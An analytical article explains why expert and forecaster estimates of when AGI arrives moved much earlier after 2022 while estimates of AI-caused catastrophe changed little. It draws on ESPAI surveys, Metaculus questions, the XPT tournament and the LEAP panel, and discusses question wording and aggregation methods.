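# Why forecasts of when AGI arrives moved far more after 2022 than forecasts of AI catastrophe

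## What the forecasts ask and how they are combined

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people across most or all cognitive work. After 2022, forecasts of when it will arrive moved earlier by a decade or more. Forecasts of whether AI will cause a global catastrophe changed much less, and the most quoted of them did not change.

The best-known figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run four times among people who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2022 the respondents taken together gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. In the 2023 round, fourteen months later, they gave the same chance for 2047. The median respondent gave a 5% chance of human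 extinction or something similar from AI in both rounds.

AI that arrives sooner leaves less time to prepare for it, so a reader might expect forecasts of catastrophe to have moved more than they did. How surprising the difference is depends on what the surveyors asked and how they combined thousands of answers into one number.

### The terms

Researchers do not agree on a definition of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. ESPAI uses a stricter concept, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is reached when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An AI that matched accountants, programmers and lawyers at their work but could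 not wire a new house might count as AGI under the RAND definition, but it would not be HLMI.

ESPAI respondents had to forecast when HLMI would be feasible, not when it would be adopted, so HLMI can exist years before employers use it. They also had to assume that science continues without major disruption, so a researcher who expected a war to halt AI development had to leave the war out of the forecast.

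An AGI date is the year by which a person or group thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. The wording of the question can shift this date by more than a year of news does. ESPAI also has a question about the "full automation of labor", which differs from HLMI mainly in that it covers all occupations instead of all tasks. In 2023 the date for the full automation question was 2116. It is therefore safer to compare how far two sources' dates moved than to compare the dates themselves.

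Questions about harm use two thresholds. In the forecasting tournaments and on the forecasting website Metaculus, a catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humanity (over 800 million people today) within five years. For ESPAI, the worst outcome is human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A plague designed with AI that killed a billion people would meet only the first definition if the survivors rebuilt, while AI systems permanently taking every important decision out of human hands without anyone dying would meet only the second. Extinction within five years would meet both. Some questions have a deadline, such as 2100, and others have none.

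An aggregate is one figure that summarises many people's forecasts. The two common aggregates, the median and the mean, can differ widely on questions about extinction because a few people give very high answers. If five forecasters put the risk at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median (the middle answer) is 5% and the mean is 15.6%. If the two most worried forecasters then raise their answers to 30% and 90%, the mean rises to 25.6% but the median stays at 5%. The median can therefore stay the same even when some forecasters become much more worried. The first set of figures is close to those in the 2023 ESPAI, where the median answer to the main extinction question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

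A conditional probability is the chance that one thing happens if another does. If AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2050, and a catastrophe has a 10% chance of following if it does, the conditional risk is 10% and the chance of both happening is 6%. People call both kinds of figure "the risk from AI", often without saying which they mean.

### The four sources

ESPAI draws a new sample of researchers for each round. Researchers qualify by having published at a leading venue, and the survey does not test their forecasting skill. In 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the team wrote to a random half of recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach from those two and four other venues, about 20,000 people. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which presents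 the 2024 round, reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

People who worry about AI might be keener to answer the survey, so recruitment matters. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. The team first offered $50 to one small pilot group and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team then offered everyone the payment, which does not depend on accuracy. About 15% of those contacted took part. The most useful check for bias is in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, which reports that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. People who worry about AI may well be over-represented, but they do not account for the overall median.

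Each round surveys a new sample, so a shift between rounds could come from different respondents rather than changed opinions. Grace and colleagues tested part of this and found that the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML, the two venues surveyed before, held views very similar to those of the whole sample.

Each respondent's answers give three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents see fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and fill in the number of years. The other half see fixed horizons (10, 20 and 40 years) and fill in the probabilities. The analysts fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, then average all the curves, weighting the two formats equally. The HLMI date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%.

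In 2023 the fixed-probability format gave a forecast of 17 years and the fixed-horizon format gave 34, and nobody knows which is more accurate. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* and found that the choice of mean or median for combining the forecasts also has a large effect.

The extinction figure is calculated much more simply. Each respondent gives a percentage, and the analysts report the median. The arrival-date figure is a mean of fitted curves, so the two can respond differently to the same change of opinion.

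There is also more than one extinction question. The 2023 respondents each received one of three versions at random:

- the chance that future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment, with no deadline (median 5%)
- the chance that human inability to control advanced AI does so, again with no deadline (median 10%)
- the first question with the words "within the next 100 years" added (median 5%).

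The unchanged 5% comes from the first version, which only 149 people answered in 2022, compared with 1,321 in 2023. Nearly everyone also answered a question that measures conditional risk, in which they assumed HLMI will exist at some point and divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad.

All of these answers were percentages, and that format may have affected them. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked the question. The lower estimates came from people who had first seen example odds of rare events. Grace and colleagues think the effect might be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to numbers, but nobody has shown how much smaller.

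Anyone with a Metaculus account can forecast, and can revise the forecast until the question closes. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) singles out this constant revision as what makes the platform's AGI forecasts interesting. Metaculus combines the forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. It awards points for accuracy once the outcome is known, which is a fair incentive on a question about next year but a weak one on a question about 2100. Forecasters also come and go, so a shift in the median can reflect both changed opinions and a changed group of forecasters.

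For AGI, Metaculus users forecast when AI will pass a list of specified tests, and Sarma and colleagues distinguish a "weak" and a "strong" version of the list. For catastrophe, Metaculus has the Ragnarök series of questions, which began in 2018. Users estimate the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and, separately, the chance that AI would be the cause if one happened. The AI risk is the product of the two. If users gave a 30% chance of a catastrophe and a 20% chance that AI would be its cause, the AI risk would be 6%. Because it depends on both estimates, worry about pandemics or nuclear war can also change it.

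The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, brought together 169 forecasters. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and related fields, and the others were superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-range questions (up to about two years). They estimated the chance of catastrophe and extinction by 2100 along with dozens of shorter-range quantities, read one another's reasons, and tried to change one another's minds.

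Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to pay the most accurate forecasters, so the Forecasting Research Institute tried other rewards. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonuses for persuasive written arguments and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts, but few participants changed their minds. The second bonus rewards knowledge of opinion, which is at best a proxy for knowledge of the future.

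The experts were not representative of their fields. According to a reader who quoted the institute's paper in a comment on the announcement, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement much concerned with existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Another commenter pointed to dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. It therefore makes more sense to read the two medians separately than to combine them. The tournament also ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is a good record of opinion just before forecast AGI dates moved, but it cannot show the change.

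The same institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies, plus 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute surveys the same panel every month and plans to continue through 2028. When the LEAP median on a repeated question moves, the most likely reason is that panelists changed their minds, which is not true of ESPAI or Metaculus. However, LEAP started too late to record what its members thought in 2022. The first three waves covered AI progress, scientific discovery and adoption, and the institute planned some questions on risk for later waves.

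LEAP results are usually medians for each group, with the public's answers reweighted to match the US population. In one early question, panelists predicted what share of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each of three scenarios for AI in 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid) as the closest match to reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first published as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after critics pointed out that an expected vote share is not a probability.

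### How an arrival date enters the risk

A date for AGI and a chance of catastrophe are connected by simple arithmetic. Divide the time up to a deadline into periods. For each period, multiply the chance that AGI arrives in it by the conditional risk, the chance that a catastrophe follows before the deadline if AGI arrives then. The sum of the products is the chance of a catastrophe from AGI by the deadline:

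P(catastrophe by deadline) = Σ P(AGI arrives in period *i*) × P(catastrophe by deadline | AGI arrives in period *i*)

This is the law of total probability, so consistent forecasts must satisfy it. It leaves out only AI catastrophes that happen without AGI, such as one caused by a weapon designed with a narrower system. A forecaster who takes these seriously has to add a separate term for them.

A hypothetical forecaster is estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100. She gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving before 2050, a 30% chance of arriving between 2050 and 2100, and a 30% chance of arriving later or never. She thinks early AGI is more dangerous, so she puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if AGI arrives in the first period and 5% if it arrives in the second. Her total is 4% + 1.5% = 5.5%. A year later, impressed by new AI systems, she raises the chance of AGI in the first period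 to 60% and lowers the chance in the second to 20%. If nothing else changes, her total rises to 6% + 1% = 7%. But if she has also become a little more hopeful about safety and lowers the risk from early AGI to 7.5%, her total is 4.5% + 1% = 5.5%. That is the same as the year before, even though she now expects AGI sooner and thinks early AGI is less dangerous.

An AGI date gives only one point on the first factor, the probability distribution over arrival times. It doesn't show the second factor, how dangerous AGI would be if it arrived in a given period. A forecaster can move the date thirteen years earlier and hold any view of that risk.

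Three explanations of the steady risk figure are worth testing, and more than one of them may be true:

- News about capability says little about how hard alignment is, that is, how hard it is to make AI systems do what people want. The events of 2022 and 2023 showed forecasters how fast AI was improving, and left their conditional risk about where it was.
- Forecasters stay near their earlier numbers. They, or the community whose figures they know, had settled on something like 5% and did not work through the sum again when the dates changed.
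- Forecasters judge the risk to be largely independent of timing. If AGI would be about as dangerous in 2035 as in 2060, moving its arrival from one year to the other changes little.

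## How far the AGI dates moved

All three explanations assume that forecasters moved their AGI dates a long way. Some did, but others moved theirs by a year or two, and the experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute consulted gave a slightly later date in 2026 than in 2022. The size of the shift to be explained therefore depends on which series of forecasts is used.

### The researcher surveys

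The most quoted shift comes from ESPAI, for which Grace and colleagues give these aggregate dates:

| Milestone | 2016 round | 2022 round | 2023 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by thirteen in the next fourteen months. Over the same two periods, the full automation date moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier, which left it 22 years earlier than in 2016. Only 97 people answered the full automation question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, against 774 in 2023, so the first two dates are less reliable. Grace and colleagues tested the 48-year change among respondents who worked from fixed probabilities, and found it statistically significant (p =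 0.005).

The 10% date for HLMI moved much less, from 2029 to 2027, which is still later than the first round's 2025. Respondents' expectations changed very little for the next few years but a good deal for the middle of the century.

Forecasts for specific tasks did not move forward by much either. Respondents in both 2022 and 2023 forecast when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, such as translating a newly discovered language or folding laundry. The dates for 21 of these moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. Respondents already expected most of the tasks within about a decade, which left less room for revision. They may also have been slow to notice what AI could already do. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives the example of writing simple Python code. The 2022 respondents expected this around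 2027 and the 2023 respondents around 2025, although AI systems could arguably do it in 2023.

Survey dates also depend on which experts respond. In 2023, respondents who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI eleven years earlier than the rest, a difference nearly as large as the whole shift between rounds. A survey that reached more of them would get an earlier date even if nobody had changed their mind. However, the full 2023 sample closely agreed with its NeurIPS and ICML authors, which is evidence against a change in respondents explaining the shift, though it does not rule it out.

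Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a short version of which appeared in 2014, reported an older poll of a different set of experts. The experts' median forecast was an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. So before the first ESPAI, one group of experts was already giving roughly the date that ESPAI respondents reached in 2023. Putting the two polls in a single series would suggest that experts had moved AGI ten to twenty years later by 2016, but the difference more likely arose because the polls asked different people.

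AI Impacts ran a fourth round of ESPAI in 2024, but its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still treated the 2023 round as the latest large survey. No widely cited survey result has replaced the 2047 date. It is based on answers researchers gave in October 2023, about a year before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

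### Metaculus

Metaculus users have forecast AGI through two questions since 2020. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets the easier test. A single system must, among other things, solve the mathematics section of the SAT (the American college entrance exam) from a picture, explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, and explain how it works. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020) sets a harder test, which includes robotic skills such as assembling a car from instructions and a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges question the machine and try to expose it.

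The medians below for 2020 to 2023 come mainly from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, a news report from about spring 2023. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023) gives those for October 2022. The general AI figures for 2020 and February 2026 come from 80,000 Hours, and the rest come from Metaculus itself.

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI |
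|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | about 50 years away |
| about spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| about spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | |
| late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | | 2033 |
| late October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| early December 2026 | | April 2030 |

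Between spring 2022 and spring 2023, the general AI median moved 26 years earlier and the weakly general one about 16. By the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the general AI median had already moved 17 of its 26 years and the weakly general median about 14 of its 16. ChatGPT and GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, can therefore explain only the last part of the shift. In the XPT debates during the months before ChatGPT, participants who expected AI sooner pointed to impressive language models, progress that had outrun earlier predictions, and other people's forecasts, which had recently moved earlier, according to Hadshar's summary. ESPAI respondents in the summer of 2022, however, still gave 2060, almost exactly the same date as in 2016.

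Only about 20 people had forecast the weakly general question in early 2020, compared with 747 by spring 2023, so newcomers could account for some of the change. Samotsvety (2023), a small team of forecasters with a strong record, met on 21 January 2023 to revise its AGI forecast. It defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a human in the top 5% who could consult experts. Hadshar reports that the team gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and 63% by 2050, and according to 80,000 Hours this was considerably earlier than its 2022 forecast. Newcomers therefore probably don't account for all of the change on Metaculus.

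After spring 2023, the Metaculus median for general AI drifted earlier, reaching April 2030 in February 2025. By 30 October 2025 it had moved later, to June 2033. The middle half of the probability ran from October 2026 to April 2038 in February, and from October 2028 to June 2045 in October. The median for Anthony's weakly general AI question also moved later, by about six months. It was still April 2027 on 31 August, so that change came in September and October.

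Events around these dates fit the movement in forecasts fairly well. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* attributes a wave of short forecasts in late 2024 and early 2025 to OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, and reports that opinion swung back in the second half of 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives one forecaster's reasons. The author had thought very fast progress in 2025 was plausible, perhaps up to systems that could complete eight-hour software tasks half the time. Progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate but not much faster, and the author came to think AGI before 2029 was substantially less likely.

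In 2026 the Metaculus median for general AI moved earlier again. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, begins with the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed that judgement two months later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes another event. When the institute began a survey on 20 April 2026, the longest software tasks that any AI system could complete 80% of the time took a human expert about an hour and a half. On 8 May the evaluation group METR published a figure of three hours and six minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median was November 2030 by late October and 15 April 2030 in early December, by which time users had listed a November forecast by the group AI Futures, which expects an intelligence explosion in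 2027, among the factors bringing the date closer. This evidence shows only that these events coincided with the median's move, since users can change a forecast without giving a reason.

The median forecast date for general AI is now eleven days from where it stood in February 2025. Forecasters moved it three years later over most of a year, then moved it back over most of another. The expected wait has shortened from five years in February 2025 to a little over three now, but the date is close to where it was in spring 2023.

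Forecasters can also predict too early, as they did on the weakly general question. In spring 2023 they gave even odds that someone would announce such a system by January 2026, but the question was still open in October 2026, with a median of September 2027. Part of the reason may be that a list of odd tests is a poor stand-in for general ability. 80,000 Hours similarly considers the general AI question too strict, because of its robotics requirement, and too lax, because a system could pass without being able to carry out long projects or produce new scientific ideas. It also objects that people who forecast AGI on Metaculus are unusually keen on AI.

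### Superforecasters and experts, 2022 and 2026

When the XPT forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, the median superforecaster expected "advanced AI" in 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The AI experts gave 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2100. Only nine of them answered, and their median estimates grew further apart during the tournament while the superforecasters' converged.

LEAP panelists answered a comparable question in that institute's survey of April and May 2026. The median expert gave 2050 and the median superforecaster gave 2047. On these numbers, the superforecasters' median moved thirteen years earlier, as much as the ESPAI researchers' did, while the experts' median moved four years later.

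Neither comparison is reliable, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked different people about different events in the XPT and LEAP. In the XPT, advanced AI was a single system that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn Montezuma's Revenge in 100 hours of play or less. It did not need a robot. Hadshar places this bar between the two Metaculus questions. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The event panelists forecast was more than half of the panel agreeing that such a system exists. The LEAP experts also include economists and policy specialists, while the nine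 in the XPT worked on AI.

The LEAP dates are also conditional. Panelists gave the year on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert and the median superforecaster each put the chance of that at 80%. The experts' conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 40% and 60%, so their overall chance reaches 50% somewhere between those years, perhaps around 2057. (This multiplies one median by another, so it is rough.) The superforecasters' unconditional 50% date must likewise be later than 2047, which makes their shift less than thirteen years.

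A follow-up survey gives the opposite impression. Between November 2022 and February 2023, after the tournament, the institute surveyed the participants again and defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or a transformation just as profound. Superforecasters gave it a 13% chance by 2070, AI experts 20%, and all experts together 25%. This definition is closer to LEAP's than the list of tests is, and by this comparison both groups have moved their forecasts a very long way. The comparison is also imperfect, because the LEAP definition leaves out physical work, but it shows that the difference between 2046 and 2050 is weak evidence. The expert date did not get earlier, which could mean that expert opinion stayed the same, or that experts came to expect AGI sooner while the institute made its definition more demanding.

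LEAP is good at measuring change within one panel. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panelists estimated how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. This is the statistician Nate Silver's ten-point ranking of technologies, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose modestly over those nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

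### Format and averaging

The raw answers that Adamczewski tabulated have the same twofold difference between the two answer formats as the fitted curves (17 years to HLMI against 34), so curve fitting did not create it. When respondents gave the number of years until a 50% chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 years. When they gave the chance of HLMI within a set number of years, the median answers were 30% for 20 years and 50% for 40 years.

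The difference between the HLMI date and the full automation date is larger still, at 69 years in 2023, and it is hard to justify because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause. Respondents to the full automation question first had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, which may have brought obstacles to mind. They may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues misread it this way when they describe the full automation estimate as one that requires economic deployment.

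Adamczewski looked at 20 works that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that quoted a date for HLMI or full automation. Six gave only the HLMI date, and none gave only the full automation date. To reflect both questions, he pooled their answers with equal weight and took the median of the individual forecasts at each point. This method gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

The switch from mean to median accounts for much of the change. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, respondents fall into two camps, one giving a probability near zero and the other near 100%. The mean falls between them, at a probability almost nobody gave, while the median jumps from one camp to the other when the majority changes. Adamczewski found that the median reaches low probabilities later than the mean and high probabilities earlier, so it produces a more confident forecast. He has very low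 confidence that the median is the better choice. He also changed the type of curve fitted to each person's answers, which made hardly any difference.

He reanalysed only the 2023 answers, so his 2073 has no counterpart for 2022 and cannot show how far the date moved.

### Which shifts are large

A bias that stays the same from one survey round to the next distorts the dates but largely cancels out when the rounds are compared. Grace and colleagues used both question formats in both years and weighted them equally, so the gap between the 17-year and 34-year answers does not undo the thirteen-year shift. Even the longer 2023 answer, 34 years, is below the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. The dates moved earlier for both HLMI and full automation. Nobody has shown that the shift would be about as large using medians instead of means.

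Metaculus's move to earlier dates in 2022 and early 2023 is the hardest of the large shifts to explain away. It appears in both questions and is much larger than the later three-year swing, and Samotsvety also revised its forecast to earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues compared surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on computing power, and similarly concluded that the move towards earlier dates is robust but its size is not.

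Other changes are small. ESPAI's date for a 10% chance of HLMI moved by two years, and its dates for narrower tasks moved by one year on average. Metaculus's median date for general AI has moved by a net of only about eighteen months since spring 2023. It is unclear whether the dates given by the XPT and LEAP experts moved earlier or later.

Measuring the shift in years can also exaggerate how much opinion changed. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method, the 2023 curve for HLMI passes 50% in 2047 and reaches 80% only in 2110. A straight line between those points gives about 56% for 2060, the year by which the 2022 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance. The curve flattens as it rises, so its actual value in 2060 is probably somewhat higher. The thirteen-year shift therefore amounts to roughly six to ten percentage points on the chance of HLMI by 2060. The 48-year shift for full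 automation may reflect an even smaller change in probability, because that curve takes more than seven centuries to climb from 50% to 80%.

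## How far the catastrophe estimates moved

ESPAI's median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment from AI stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023. Over roughly the same period, Metaculus forecasters raised their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 from about 3% to about 6%. The common claim that risk estimates did not change is therefore true of ESPAI but not of Metaculus.

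### The researcher survey

Grace and colleagues give these results for the question about the long-run effects of HLMI, whose worst outcome is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and for the direct questions about extinction or disempowerment:

| Question | Median 2022 | Median 2023 | Mean 2022 | Mean 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% |
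| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 5% | 5% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from inability to control AI | 10% | 10% | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances within 100 years | not asked | 5% | not asked | 14.4% |

The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in 2016, so all three medians over seven years are the same. AI Impacts lists the 2024 results as still to come.

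On the direct question about AI advances, the median stayed at 5% and the mean rose by only half a percentage point. The gap between the lower and upper quartiles was 19 percentage points in both years. Respondents therefore disagreed considerably, since at least a quarter of them must have answered 19% or higher.

The 2022 figures come from only 149 answers, which vary so widely that the mean has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way (a rough calculation from the published standard deviation). The data rule out a rise in the mean from 16% to 22%, but not a rise of two or three points.

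The wording of the question changed the median more than a year of news did. In both rounds, the median probability of extinction was 10% when the question asked about losing control of AI and 5% when it asked about AI advances in general. Losing control is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so the first probability can't be higher than the second. Different people answered each version, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but the answers are inconsistent as a group. Mentioning loss of control may have made the risk seem larger by bringing a particular kind of disaster to mind.

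The one clear change in the survey was a fall in the mean chance respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome, from 14% to 9%. The share who gave it at least 10% also fell, from 48% to 38%. Sampling error is an unlikely explanation, because with 559 respondents in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, a ten-point fall is more than four standard errors. Grace and colleagues found that the average probability of extreme outcomes fell slightly at both ends, good and bad, so part of the change was a move towards the middle rather than greater optimism. The direct extinction question showed no similar fall, and a five-point drop in its mean would probably have been visible even with the small 2022 sample.

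It isn't clear why the results of the two questions differ, but the format may be one reason. On the question about long-run effects, respondents have to divide a fixed 100% among the outcomes, so anything that makes a middling outcome seem more likely takes probability away from the extremes. The direct question has no competing outcomes. According to the figures in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the average 2023 respondent gave 23% to extremely good, 29% to good, 21% to neutral, 18% to bad and 9% to extremely bad outcomes. The medians for the same outcomes add up to only 75%. The median leaves out much of the probability that a minority puts on the extremes.

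ESPAI medians on other questions about the world after HLMI were as steady as the median on extinction. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become explosive within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years.

### Metaculus

The Ragnarök questions, written by a user called Tamay, give the risk of an AI catastrophe as the product of the chance of any catastrophe by 2100 and the chance that AI would be the cause. Multiplying this by the answer to a third question, how likely an AI catastrophe would be to reduce the population by 95% or more, gives the risk of near-extinction from AI. The latest community median on Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) was 35%, probably from late 2025. By mid-2026, the medians on the other two questions were a 25% chance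 that AI would be the cause and a 30% chance that it would kill nearly everyone if it was. Together these give a risk of 35% × 25% = 8.75% for an AI catastrophe and 8.75% × 30% = about 2.6% for near-extinction.

The doubling appears in a different aggregate. Besides the community median, Metaculus calculates a forecast that gives more weight to users with better records on questions whose answers are already known. Those weighted forecasts for 2100 changed as follows:

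| Risk by 2100 | 19 June 2022 | 24 September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 3.06% | 6.16% |
| Near-extinction from AI | 1.56% | 3.39% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 1.87% | 2.86% |
| Catastrophe from biotechnology | 2.21% | 1.52% |

Dividing the probability of near-extinction by the probability of catastrophe gives the third factor, which was 51% in 2022 and 55% in 2023. So forecasters came to think an AI catastrophe was twice as likely, but only slightly more likely to kill nearly everyone if it happened.

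The table doesn't separate the other two factors. Forecasters could have become more afraid of catastrophe in general or attributed a larger share of the risk to AI. The second probably mattered more, because a general increase in fear should have raised the estimates for every cause, but the estimate for biotechnology fell by almost a third. By September 2023, AI accounted for more of the estimated catastrophe risk than nuclear war and biotechnology combined, and for more than nine-tenths of the estimated near-extinction risk.

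The rise fits the shift to earlier forecast dates for AGI. Over the year to spring 2023, the Metaculus median for general AI moved 26 years closer. Someone who expects AGI in 2031 instead of 2057 has 26 more years before 2100 in which AGI could go wrong, so we would expect them to raise the second factor. But the same news could also have raised estimates of the risk directly, by making AI seem more dangerous, and we can't separate these effects with only two readings.

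The latest community medians can't be used to extend the weighted forecasts to 2026, because the two aggregates are very different. At one point, the community medians on the Ragnarök questions implied a 12% chance that the population would fall by 95% from any cause by 2100, while the weighted forecasts implied under 4%. The apparent rise from 6.16% in the 2023 weighted forecasts to 8.75% in the current community medians therefore doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind.

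Community medians can be compared with earlier community medians, and these have mostly fallen. The dates of some of the readings are uncertain, but the number of forecasters on a question grows over time, which gives the order:

| Question | Earlier medians (forecasters) | Latest median (forecasters) |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100 from any cause | 30% (347) | 35% (413) |
| AI the cause, if a catastrophe happens | 35% (368), then 30% (384) | 25% (468) |
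| Near-extinction, if AI is the cause | 68% (226), then 45% (241) | 30% (329) |

The 35% for AI's share was the median on Tamay's question when 368 people had forecast. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) had it at 30% a little later, with forecasts ranging from 10% to 67%. The earlier medians on the first and third questions come from Metaculus' *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* and Tamay's question about near-extinction.

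Multiplying the earliest reading in each row gives a 10.5% chance of an AI catastrophe and about a 7% chance of near-extinction. The latest readings give 8.75% and 2.6%. These products are approximate because the readings in each set don't all come from the same month. By this measure, forecasters' estimate of the risk of catastrophe has fallen a little, and their estimate of the risk of near-extinction has fallen by nearly two-thirds.

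Much of the second fall comes from the question about near-extinction, whose median is easily moved. According to Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), it was 68% with 226 forecasters and 45% with 241. Fifteen new forecasters, plus an unknown number of old ones who revised their answers, moved it by 23 points. Forecasts at the time were spread from 13% to 86%, and when opinion is that divided, a few people in the middle can move the median a lot.

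The smaller fall in AI's share of the risk may be connected with the AGI date. Between February 2025 and mid-2026, the median date for AGI moved from April 2030 to February 2033. Forecasters who expected AGI later might well give AI a smaller share, just as they raised the risk in 2022 and 2023 when they expected AGI sooner. The earlier estimates of AI's share are undated, though, so it may have fallen before the AGI date moved. The AGI date has since moved back to April 2030. An estimate of AI's share from this winter would help test the connection, because the share should rise again if the date affects forecasters' risk estimates.

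Other Metaculus questions give quite different figures for similar events. On lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024), 76 forecasters gave a median of 2%. On a much more popular question, about whether humans will go extinct by 2100 from any cause, the median has been 0.3% to 0.5%. These answers don't strictly contradict the Ragnarök figures, because a 95% fall would leave about 400 million people alive, and a population below 5,000 is not necessarily extinct. But they are hard to reconcile. If AI had a 2% chance of leaving fewer than 5,000 people, and humanity had a 0.5% chance of dying out, then some people would have to survive until 2100 in at least three-quarters of such disasters.

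Some of the discrepancy comes from different people forecasting on each question, and scoring may also contribute. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to award or collect points, so forecasters score best on an extinction question by predicting close to zero. Metaculus users have joked about this in the comments. But few people are likely to care about their Metaculus score in 2100, so the incentive is tiny.

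### Forecasts with only one reading

In 2022, the XPT participants estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by three deadlines:

| Group (median) | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Domain experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

In June 2022, when the tournament began, the weighted Metaculus forecast for 2100 was 3.06%, between the two groups' estimates but much closer to the superforecasters'. The experts' estimate was almost six times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 35 times for 2030. For extinction from AI by 2100, the experts gave 3% and the superforecasters 0.38%.

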